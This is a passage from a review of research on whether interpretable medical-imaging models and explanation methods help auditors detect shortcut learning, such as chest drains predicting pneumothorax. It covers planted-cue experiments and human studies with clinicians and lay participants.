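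For shortcuts, the definition of sufficiency is a larger concern than the proof. If drains predict pneumothorax in that archive, the drain is part of the information an image contains about the diagnosis. A model that fully met the condition would then have to encode the drain in its unnamed part, unless the rest of the image made the drain redundant. "Benign" in this debate means harmless to a person who corrects concepts, so a developer who used the term for a hospital model would need to test separately for harm to patients without a drain.

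Saralajew and colleagues also accept some leakage, but say someone must find the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. That seems the better rule for an auditor, since an unexplained gain in accuracy is how a shortcut first appears.

### Concept lists taken from a black box

The remaining option is to build the concept list from the model's behaviour. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained black box (the teacher) and a large pool of unnamed visual patterns that a separate network has extracted from images. The method looks for images on which the current bottleneck disagrees most with the teacher, finds image areas that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference. It repeats this until the bottleneck nearly matches the teacher. An automated system then proposes names for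 the selected patterns, and a person should check those names.

With this method, no one has to think of the cue in advance. If a teacher relied on chest drains and the pool contained a pattern for drains, the method would tend to select it, because it selects concepts for agreement with the teacher. Stammer and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, a bottleneck built from a teacher with a shortcut will reproduce the shortcut. They argue that a short list should make the shortcut easier to spot and remove, but they did not test this with reviewers. The method cannot select a cue that is missing from the pool, and a plausible name can hide that the model uses a concept for the wrong reason.

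Medical images may also require a long concept list. On three collections of everyday images, the bottleneck needed 27 concepts or fewer to reach 90 per cent of its full accuracy. On skin lesions, the study's only medical image collection, it needed 135 concepts to reach 90 per cent and more than 270 to reach 98 per cent.

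## Tests with planted shortcuts

It is hard to test on an ordinary hospital archive whether a short concept list, or any other display, makes a shortcut easier to spot, because nobody has a complete list of the cues a model uses there. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut. They tie a cue to one label in the training images, train a model that relies on the cue, and check whether an explanation reveals it.

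### Ways of planting a cue

The simplest way to plant a shortcut is to change an image's pixels. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), which tests explanations that redraw an image to change its diagnosis, put a black dot with a nine-pixel radius in the centre of 90 per cent of the sick patients' X-rays in a public pneumonia dataset. Editing tools such as *RoentMod* can add more realistic features without changing the rest of the anatomy.

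Researchers can also plant a shortcut without altering any images, by choosing which patients enter the training set. Won (2025) did this with breast MRI scans in *SpurBreast*, selecting patients so that a feature such as ethnicity predicted the tumour label in training but not in the final test. The pneumonia experiment used the same method to tie the hospital to the diagnosis in ProtoPNet's training data.

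A model may not rely on a planted cue. To check, researchers add the cue to images that lack it and count how often the prediction changes, as in the skin-lesion test with pasted patches. If the prediction usually changes, a good explanation of that model has to show the cue, so researchers can check explanations against it.

### Enlarged hearts with a tag, bright lines or a covered edge

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted cues in CheXpert X-rays and trained models to diagnose cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The cues imitated artefacts that occur in practice: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the machine can cause, and a slanting obstruction covering part of the lower image. For each cue, they trained models with the cue on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive images and none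 of the negative images.

The test images contained the cue in the same proportion as the training images, and the AUC rose with the share of positives that were marked, reaching almost 1 when all of them were.

Sun and colleagues then scored explanations with two measures. Confounder sensitivity is the fraction of the cue's pixels that fall within the 10 per cent of pixels the explanation marks most strongly, so it is 1 when those pixels include the whole cue. Explanation correlation compares the explanations of one image with and without the cue, and is 1 if they have the same pattern and near 0 if they are unrelated. If the cue changed the prediction, the explanation should change too, so a low correlation is good. They computed both measures only on images whose prediction flipped when the cue was added or removed, up to 100 per test.

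The team applied five post-hoc methods to a conventional network (ResNet50):

- Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM follow the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel or internal feature.
- LIME and SHAP divide the image into segments and estimate how much each segment contributes to the output.
- Gifsplanation uses a generative model to alter the image until the prediction changes.

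They compared these with Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable model. Attri-Net produces a map of the image evidence for each disease, then makes its predictions from those maps alone, using a simple logistic regression.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP was extremely good at finding tags but weak on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute its success with tags to its segments, which can easily cover a small tag completely. Attri-Net had the most balanced results and was the only method that marked the lines in a way a person could understand. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the cue, so its maps could not be used to tell a model with a shortcut from one without.

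Confounder sensitivity is generous when the cue is small. A tag that covers 2 per cent of the image gets a perfect score if it lies within the top 10 per cent of pixels, even though four fifths of those pixels are elsewhere. But an obstruction that covers 20 per cent of the image cannot score above 0.5. A random map would score about 0.1. Sun and colleagues chose not to penalise marks outside the cue because they may also be correct, and in their examples Attri-Net marked the heart as well as the cue. That is reasonable, but the score therefore does not measure how easily a person would pick out the tag.

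The paper measures sensitivity only on images where adding the cue changed the prediction, which causes problems at both ends of the scale. It treats a sensitivity of 0 as ideal for models that never saw the cue in training, but a faithful explanation should mark the cue on any image where it changed the prediction. At 100 per cent, some results are missing because no image met the rule. This is surprising, since reliance on the cue should be strongest there, and the paper does not explain it.

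Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify this kind of fault, and that Attri-Net's result supports Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models. The support is narrow because they tested only one such model. They dropped a second, CoDA-Net, because it needed lengthy tuning for each experiment. Attri-Net also produces attribution maps, which look like heatmaps to an auditor. It has no stored examples to review and no named concepts with weights, so the study doesn't test prototype models or CBMs.

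Software that already had the cue's outline did all the scoring, so the study shows that the cue was on the display but does not show whether an auditor would have noticed or objected to it. The team calls experiments with people the ultimate test and left them for future work.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the person using an explanation does not know which cue to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. They paired each planted cue with a single class. In the hand X-rays, that class was "pre-puberty", and the cues were a tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes and a blurred background.

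To establish which models relied on a cue, the team defined a spurious score. For a cue tied to class j, it is

spurious score = P(the model predicts j once the cue is added | the model did not predict j before)

If adding the tag to 1,000 hand X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups moves 900 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The team classed a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any cue, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. These thresholds separate the two groups clearly, but they leave out models that rely on a cue only part of the time. A model that switched to "pneumothorax" for 40 per cent of patients when a drain appeared would be in neither group, and many hospital models may behave this way.

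The team compared explanations using three measures. The known-cue measure compares a spurious model's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. The unknown-cue measure compares the spurious model's explanations with the normal model's on images without the cue. If they look alike, the explanations would not alert an auditor who saw only such images. The false-alarm measure checks whether the normal model's explanations resemble the spurious model's on images with the cue. A variant compares the normal model's explanations with the ideal map of the cue.

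The team compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They considered 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. The table shows how closely four kinds of heatmap matched the ideal map on hand X-rays.

| Heatmap method | Tag, model relies on it | Tag, model ignores it | Blur, model relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
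| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they marked it only somewhat less when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the marking hardly differed between the two models, and the input gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A bright patch over a hospital tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods gave a usable sign of the blur.

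The ideal map gives all the relevance to the cue, but a model can respond strongly to a tag and still use the bones, and a faithful heatmap of that model would score below 1. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing columns than for grading the methods.

The unknown-cue results are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. For the tag on hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation had a similarity score of 0.75, so its heatmaps looked much the same whether or not the model had a shortcut. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their heatmaps differed. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. That seems right in practice, because an auditor normally has no shortcut-free model for comparison, and a heatmap of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

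The rarer a cue is, the more images an auditor needs to check to find it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, make the general point that sensible heatmaps for some images do not rule out a shortcut, since those images may lack the cue. If 2 per cent of X-rays have a tag, an auditor who opens 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing no tags.

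#### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a concept activation method. A person collects example images of a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates them from other images. TCAV then measures how much a class score changes along that direction. TCAV runs after training, and unlike a CBM, the network it tests does not have to use the concept.

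TCAV detected the model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the team supplied that cue as a concept, but it did not detect reliance on the blur even when they supplied it. When they used only clinical concepts, regions of the hand such as the wrist and the finger joints, the concept scores of normal and spurious models did not differ significantly. With so few concepts the test could have missed a modest difference, but the result fits the problem of cues missing from a CBM's concept list. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

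ACE is an automatic concept discovery method that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The last method, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a given image. When the model relied on the shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images for an image with the cue also had the cue. An auditor could notice this, but only by choosing an image with the cue. The share of top-ranked images in the correct class, another common check on such rankings, rose when the model relied on a shortcut, so it could give false confidence.

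### A blinded study with 200 people

To find out whether explanations help people in practice, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to assess a dog-breed model and rate how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The team also divided participants into two groups and told only one that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

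| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: spurious model | Told: sound model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No method led uninformed participants to reject the spurious model. Warned participants rejected it only when they used TCAV and the cue was visible. The warning alone did not help, since the informed control group rated the spurious model 4.

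The medians are slightly more favorable to the explanations. Uninformed people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point below the sound one, the same gap as in the informed TCAV group. They gave it a 3, so they became less sure of the model but did not reject it. That might be enough in a hospital that investigates every doubtful model, but a 3 does not stop a deployment. People who saw influential images gave the sound model a 3 as well, so their ratings did not separate the two models.

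The participants were 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 people with major familiarity with the field, 47 with limited familiarity and 52 with none. The task concerned dogs, so it required no medical knowledge. A radiologist might recognise a misplaced hospital tag faster than the participants recognised a cue on a dog photograph, or might accept a clinical-looking cue that the participants would have questioned.

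Sun and colleagues found that some explanations reliably identify a planted cue, while Adebayo and colleagues doubted that explanations are much use. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the two studies asked different questions. Both of Sun and colleagues' measures require the researcher to know the cue, either to outline its pixels or to remove it from the image. When the cue is known, Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps mark a visible tag. Sun and colleagues did not test the situation an auditor faces before deployment, when nobody has said what to look for.

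### The missing test of prototype and concept models

Adebayo and colleagues studied only post-hoc explanations. No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have planted a shortcut in X-rays and tested whether a prototype model or a concept bottleneck model exposes it. The closest experiments either used other kinds of images or did not plant a shortcut.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, put coloured squares at random positions in the training photographs of three of five bird species and left them out of the test photographs. ProtoPNet, with two prototypes per species, learned the squares whenever they were present, and they appeared among its prototypes, where a person could see them. The team also used COVID-19 chest X-rays, but these contained natural cues, so there was no ground truth to check the prototypes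 against.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) repeated the idea with a differently coloured square for each of 100 bird species, and again found prototypes that focused on the squares. Lay users then removed these prototypes, but they had been told to look for ones focused on the added patches, so they already knew the cue. In the stop-sign experiment, however, one model relied on a yellow square that none of its prototypes clearly displayed.

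Two studies used medical images but did not plant a shortcut. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third model on mammograms, and found that even the prototypes relevant to the diagnosis were not fully pure. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) examined concept-score heatmaps from CBMs trained on CheXpert. For several concepts, the heatmap highlighted an area outside the region marked by annotators. When every image of a class had the same concept labels, the heatmaps for all the concepts were very similar, so the model was using the same features to predict all of them. In such a model, a chest drain could raise a clinical concept's score, but these experiments do not show that it would.

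The results for post-hoc methods are a reason to run the missing test on inherently interpretable models. Prototype models might do better with unknown cues, because an auditor can review their crops without first choosing an image that contains the cue. CBMs may share TCAV's difficulty with cues that nobody listed as concepts. In a straightforward experiment, researchers would plant a tag and a blur at several strengths, use the spurious score to confirm that the models rely on them, and give the crops or concept weights to auditors who do not know which models are sound.

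### What a planted cue leaves out

Even that experiment would be easier than a real audit, because a pasted tag has nothing to do with the patient, while natural cues follow illness and care. In a supplementary experiment, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) had an image-and-text model classify CheXpert X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts the model used most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Such wires show that a doctor suspected illness, and they are more common in sicker patients. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) gives the similar example of a catheter in a patient with pneumonia.

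Planting a shortcut affects the auditor's judgement as well as the model. Everyone agrees that a pasted "MGH" tag is no sign of bone age, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the cue is improper. With a chest drain the auditor does have to decide, and the drain also comes with changes in the lung. Erasing a pasted tag restores the original image, but a patient with a drain may have a partly re-expanded lung, and no one has an X-ray of the same moment without the drain.

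In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) selected 1,152 CheXpert patients, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so that a real drain predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of disease and drain where the model does worst, was 33.3 per cent for a simple classifier on frozen image features and 56.0 per cent for the same classifier trained on balanced groups. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points, but the 22.7-point gap is much larger than that.

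The team then trained the classifier to ignore the drain. They closed most of the gap by suppressing a single direction in the network's features that separated images with drains from those without. Suppressing eight directions worked better. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is because drains vary in side, course and position, or because other cues, such as monitor leads and image borders, appeared with them. A coloured square has neither complication, which may be why one prototype captures it so well.

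The second explanation points to a drawback of planting by selection. Researchers know which cue they selected, but not everything that came with it. They may not even know exactly which images contain the cue. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a training set in which 75 per cent of pneumothorax cases had a drain. It identified the drains with an automatic detector, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and kept only the X-rays with very high or very low scores. This guards against wrong labels but probably favours obvious drains over faint ones. Researchers can be more certain about a cue they paste into an image, though the image may contain other shortcuts. When Bontempelli and colleagues trained their model to avoid the coloured squares, it occasionally used the water behind the bird.

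Some natural cues, such as scanner processing and file compression, affect every pixel of an image. Of the cues that Sun's and Adebayo's teams planted, only the blur resembles them. Neither confounder sensitivity nor an ideal heatmap has a clear meaning for such cues.

There is some evidence that planted and natural cues have similar effects inside a network. Earlier work with artificial cues found that a red square affects a network's confidence in its later layers, and uniform noise in its earlier ones. Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MedCLIP by attaching a small classifier after each of its 16 blocks. On images with and without drains, the classifiers' confidence diverged from block 13 onwards, as with the red square. On Spanish X-rays from two makes of scanner, confidence in the pneumothorax task jumped at block 3, as with the noise. But one scanner's test images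 included only four pneumothoraces. They also carried an "R" marker in the corner, so the team could not tell whether the model was responding to the scanner or to the letter.

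## What human auditors notice and what they accept

Even when a display clearly shows a radiologist a chest drain, the radiologist still has to decide whether a pneumothorax model should use it.

### Missing a cue and accepting it

An audit can therefore fail because the auditor misses the cue, for example when the prototype's box lies over healthy lung or the shortcut is an invisible trace of file compression. It can also fail because the auditor sees the cue, understands that the model uses it, and considers that reasonable.

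The hospital ends up with a faulty model whether an auditor misses the shortcut cue or sees it and accepts it. A more exact display or a longer concept list helps an auditor who missed the cue, but not one who accepted it. It could even make matters worse, because a crop that shows a tube clearly may reassure an auditor who associates tubes with pneumothorax.

Most experiments record only the participants' verdict on a model, not the reason for it. In Adebayo and colleagues' 200-person study, uninformed participants gave a faulty dog classifier a middling rating. Some may have overlooked the planted cue, while others may have seen it and not minded.

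### Why a chest drain passes for evidence

Some shortcuts are easy to reject once somebody has seen them. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes a model that learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the training data, because hospitals put them in intensive care and treated them aggressively. A doctor who reads the rule will object at once, since it contradicts ordinary medical knowledge. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, in which a priest's visit was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. No doctor would call the visit medical evidence, however well it may predict death.

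Neither objection applies to a chest drain. It is a medical device, unlike a priest's visit or a hospital's metal token, and it points in the expected direction, unlike the asthma rule. A radiologist reading an old film would reasonably infer pneumothorax from a drain. The remaining objection is that the drain appears in the image only after someone has made the diagnosis.

That objection is decisive for a model that triages new patients, none of whom has a drain yet.

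Suppose a hospital wants to use the model on patients who are already being treated. The drain is weaker evidence here than it looks, because the doctor already knows the diagnosis and wants to find out whether any air remains in the chest. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with drains, 40 still have air. A model that relies on the drain calls all 100 positive, including the 60 whose lungs have fully re-expanded. Because every patient has a drain, it can't help rank one patient above another, and a model that used nothing else would have an AUC of 0.5 in this group.

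Inferring pneumothorax from a drain is sound in the training archive, which mixes treated patients with people who never had the condition, but it fails in both clinical uses. Even on a mixed ward, where the case for keeping the cue is strongest because patients with drains are more likely than others to have air in the chest, a score based on the drain adds little because the staff already know who has one.

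To apply the timing objection, an auditor could ask of each prototype or concept whether the feature could be in the picture before anyone had made the diagnosis. A drain and the plaster cast in the ankle model both fail this test. The metal side marker passes, because technicians place it before anyone reads the film, so the auditor would also need to ask whether the feature has anything to do with the disease. The emergency view of the hip arguably passes both tests, because immobility is a real sign of a broken hip. Only someone who knows when the hospital uses that view would see a problem.

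People can reject a clinical-looking cue on these grounds. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* calls its "wiring" concept "an obvious shortcut". But its researchers were studying shortcuts and already had this objection in mind. A radiologist who is asked only whether a model looks sensible might not think of it.

### Repeated backgrounds that few people minded

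*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people object when an explanation suggests that a model uses an irrelevant feature. The 59 participants, recruited through a university, looked at photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous" by a simulated AI. The explanation was five other photographs that the AI supposedly treated as similar, much like a prototype display that shows several training patches.

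The AI is presumably using any feature that all five photographs share with the original scene and ignoring any feature that varies. The researchers controlled four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faces, what the person is doing and the background. The first three bear on danger, but the background was irrelevant here because all the photographs came from one railway testing facility. Participants saw 128 explanations each and rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

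| Feature | Mean rating when all five photographs matched | Mean rating when the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants sensibly preferred an AI that kept track of the relevant features. They should also have rated it lower for keeping the same background, but they rated it 1.4 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most individuals also showed little preference. Forty people rated the two kinds of explanation within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background, and only five preferred a varied one.

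The results were worse when the AI seemed to have stopped using distance, the most important feature. In those cases, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, even though an AI that ignores distance and keeps the background has learned a shortcut.

The participants had watched a video warning that concept images could be too similar, and that this casts doubt on whether an AI will recognise new images. An exact repetition of the background is hard to overlook, so most participants probably saw it and didn't mind. The ratings alone cannot prove this, since someone who never looked at the background would give the same scores.

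Müller and Klausing suggest that instead of asking what the AI uses, people ask the easier question of which things in the pictures matter, and ignore the rest. If radiologists do the same with a pneumothorax model, they will ignore a hospital token because it is unrelated to the lung and give the model credit for using a drain because it is related, so both shortcuts would pass the audit.

That is a hypothesis about radiologists, whom the study did not test. Its participants were novices judging a simulated system, and they knew far less about railway safety than a radiologist knows about chests. A radiologist might well find it odd that the same token appears in all five crops. But the study also made the repetition unusually easy to see. As Müller and Klausing point out, a real display might show only pictures taken in sunny weather, with no scene appearing twice. The radiology equivalent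 would be patches that all come from one make of scanner. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that showing more patches per prototype will be enough, but it does not estimate how often radiologists would be fooled.

### Believing a single prediction

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested prototype models on people. They recruited 950 online workers for 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a model's explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

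The study compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with three inherently interpretable models: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image regions; ProtoPNet; and ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks for one prototype after another. The last column below covers photographs that the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Right species chosen from four (%) |
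|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Participants using ProtoPNet still believed correct predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5.2 points for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM came first in the task with four options, so the results don't establish that either kind of explanation is better.

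Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matched part of the photograph. These ratings had almost no correlation with the model's own scores for ProtoTree (0.06) and no significant relationship with them for ProtoPNet. This matches what Hoffmann and colleagues had found by manipulating images.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE doesn't accurately present how these models work. HIVE hides the similarity scores, splits the prototypes by class and asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people judge very differently. The criticism is fair, but Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because pilot participants found the originals overwhelming. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one bird would give an auditor ten prototypes to work through, with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights.

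The bigger limitation for detecting shortcuts is asking people to judge predictions one at a time. A model that detects drains is usually right about patients who have them, so people are usually right to believe those predictions. Their judgments can reveal errors, but they hardly test whether people would see why the model gets the easy cases right.

### Seeing how a model works while using it

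*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that seeing inside a model can make its mistakes harder to correct. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the model's coefficients.

One test case was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this overestimate than people with the black box. They were better at anticipating a simple model's predictions, but that didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

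The researchers attribute the disadvantage to information overload, and their other two experiments fit that explanation. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among participants who also saw a message pointing out the apartment's unusual layout. The third experiment changed several things at once, so the evidence that the message helps is stronger than the evidence that estimating first helps.

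The same paper also supports transparency in a way that matters more for an audit. The researchers knew which apartments would fool the model because they had read its coefficients. They saw a weight of $350,000 per bathroom, so they looked for an apartment with too many bathrooms, and they comment that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants had the same coefficients but were pricing one apartment after another. An auditor of a pneumothorax model is in the researchers' position, with time to look at a weight and ask which patients it will cause the model to misclassify. This advantage depends on the model's parts having clear meanings, which a bathroom count has but a crop of chest wall may not.

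### Clinicians with biased or mistaken advice

Clinicians have medical knowledge that online workers lack, but it does not seem to protect them much from biased AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA*. The team asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

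The study's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases, and each clinician encountered one of them. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always gave a high likelihood of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease when a particular image filter had been applied to the X-ray.

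Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps may have slightly reduced the harm from the biased models, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), and even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

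The heatmaps had marked the irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both what a heatmap communicates and the explanation itself. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the bones still has to infer that the model is using the patient's age. Even clinicians who inferred this might not have objected, since old age does make pneumonia more likely and obesity does make heart failure more likely. The third bias, the filter, has no similar medical justification. The overall figures pool the three biases, and comparing the filter with the other two would directly test whether plausible cues are harder to reject.

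The study's design made detection difficult because each clinician saw only three cases with the biased model and was asked to diagnose patients, not to judge the model.

In 2022, another team compared two styles of explanation by giving 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Half of the explanations were local, with a box around the suspicious region. The others were example-based and showed a typical X-ray of the diagnosis the AI had suggested, similar to a prototype made from a whole image.

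| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box (%) | Correct diagnoses with an example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

Physicians accepted advice faster when it was explained with boxes than with examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. The extra time they took with examples might be useful in an audit, but it did not reliably help them catch more errors. There were few cases of wrong advice, however.

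Two of the eight X-rays showed a pneumothorax. With correct advice, 95 per cent of the physicians' answers on these were correct. With advice that wrongly gave pneumonia as the diagnosis, 23 per cent were (26 of 115). The physicians had opened the X-ray before they saw the advice, but unlike the participants in the third apartment experiment, they didn't have to commit to an answer first. No group worked without advice, so we don't know how many would have found the pneumothorax alone. Still, the wrong advice probably caused most of the failures, because a group of mostly radiologists did so well with correct advice.

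#### Real prototype and concept models

The experiments with clinicians described so far used heatmaps or simulated explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, a working part-prototype model that estimates fetal age from an ultrasound image. Each clinician judged 65 images alone, then with the model's predictions, then with its prototypes as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and to 14.3 with the prototypes, but the second improvement was not significant. The model alone had an error of 9.4 days.

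The clinicians' confidence rose slightly when they saw the prototypes, but some performed worse with them. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent of images after seeing the prototypes, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including the clinicians' age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital with a single auditor would be relying partly on luck.

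Some of the sonographers noticed that the model's reasoning differed from a clinician's. One wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", in effect rejecting the model's reasoning, although the model was much more accurate than the clinicians. Unfamiliar evidence therefore does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut, and an auditor who assumed it did would discard good models.

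In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), six radiologists used a model that gives both attributes and prototypes as explanations. They found the explanations helpful and close to their own way of deciding. But the explanations could also increase their confidence in the model when it was wrong, as one would expect if familiar-looking evidence makes readers less cautious.

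*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on concept bottleneck models. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with a model that scored 22 concepts. They could move a slider to correct any score and see how the model's diagnosis changed. Seven of them made 93 changes in all. Accuracy was 78.6 per cent for those who made changes and 78.0 per cent for those who didn't.

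The model was right about seven of the ten images. When the doctors left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model 81.8 per cent of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. When the doctors changed a concept, they had agreed with the model's first answer 65.6 per cent of the time. The researchers think the sliders used to change concepts helped the doctors calibrate their trust, but the doctors may have used them when they already doubted the answer.

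### When people do find the fault

Furby and colleagues also ran a larger study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a concept model. Its concepts included the total value of the player's cards and whether the player held an ace. One version misread some cards because it had trained on a different design for aces and sevens. Players corrected about two misread concepts per hand throughout the session, but made fewer and fewer changes where the model had read the cards properly. They could find the errors because the cards were on the screen and anyone can count them. A radiologist checking a score for "lung lucency" cannot be as certain, particularly when the lung is only slightly abnormal.

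The players also did better with concept explanations than with the model's advice alone, so explanations can help. Furby and colleagues cite two further experiments in which people chose concepts to delete from a model after the data had changed. Deleting the concepts they chose worked better than random deletion and nearly as well as automatic methods. Those participants knew their job was to improve the model and could compare its concepts with sample images.

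Müller and Klausing convincingly explain why people spotted bias better in earlier studies than in theirs. The earlier displays mostly isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on a radiological image, so viewers saw the whole problem in a small patch. In the railway photographs, the background appeared with a person, an action and a distance, and people had to infer its role from repetition. This is another argument for pure prototypes, though they would help less with a cue that auditors consider legitimate.

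### No blinded audit by radiologists

No published study appears to have given a prototype or concept model with a natural shortcut to radiologists who did not know about the shortcut, and measured how many objected. The field is large enough to have produced such a study. Le and colleagues counted 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging up to 7 November 2026, 234 of them on classification.

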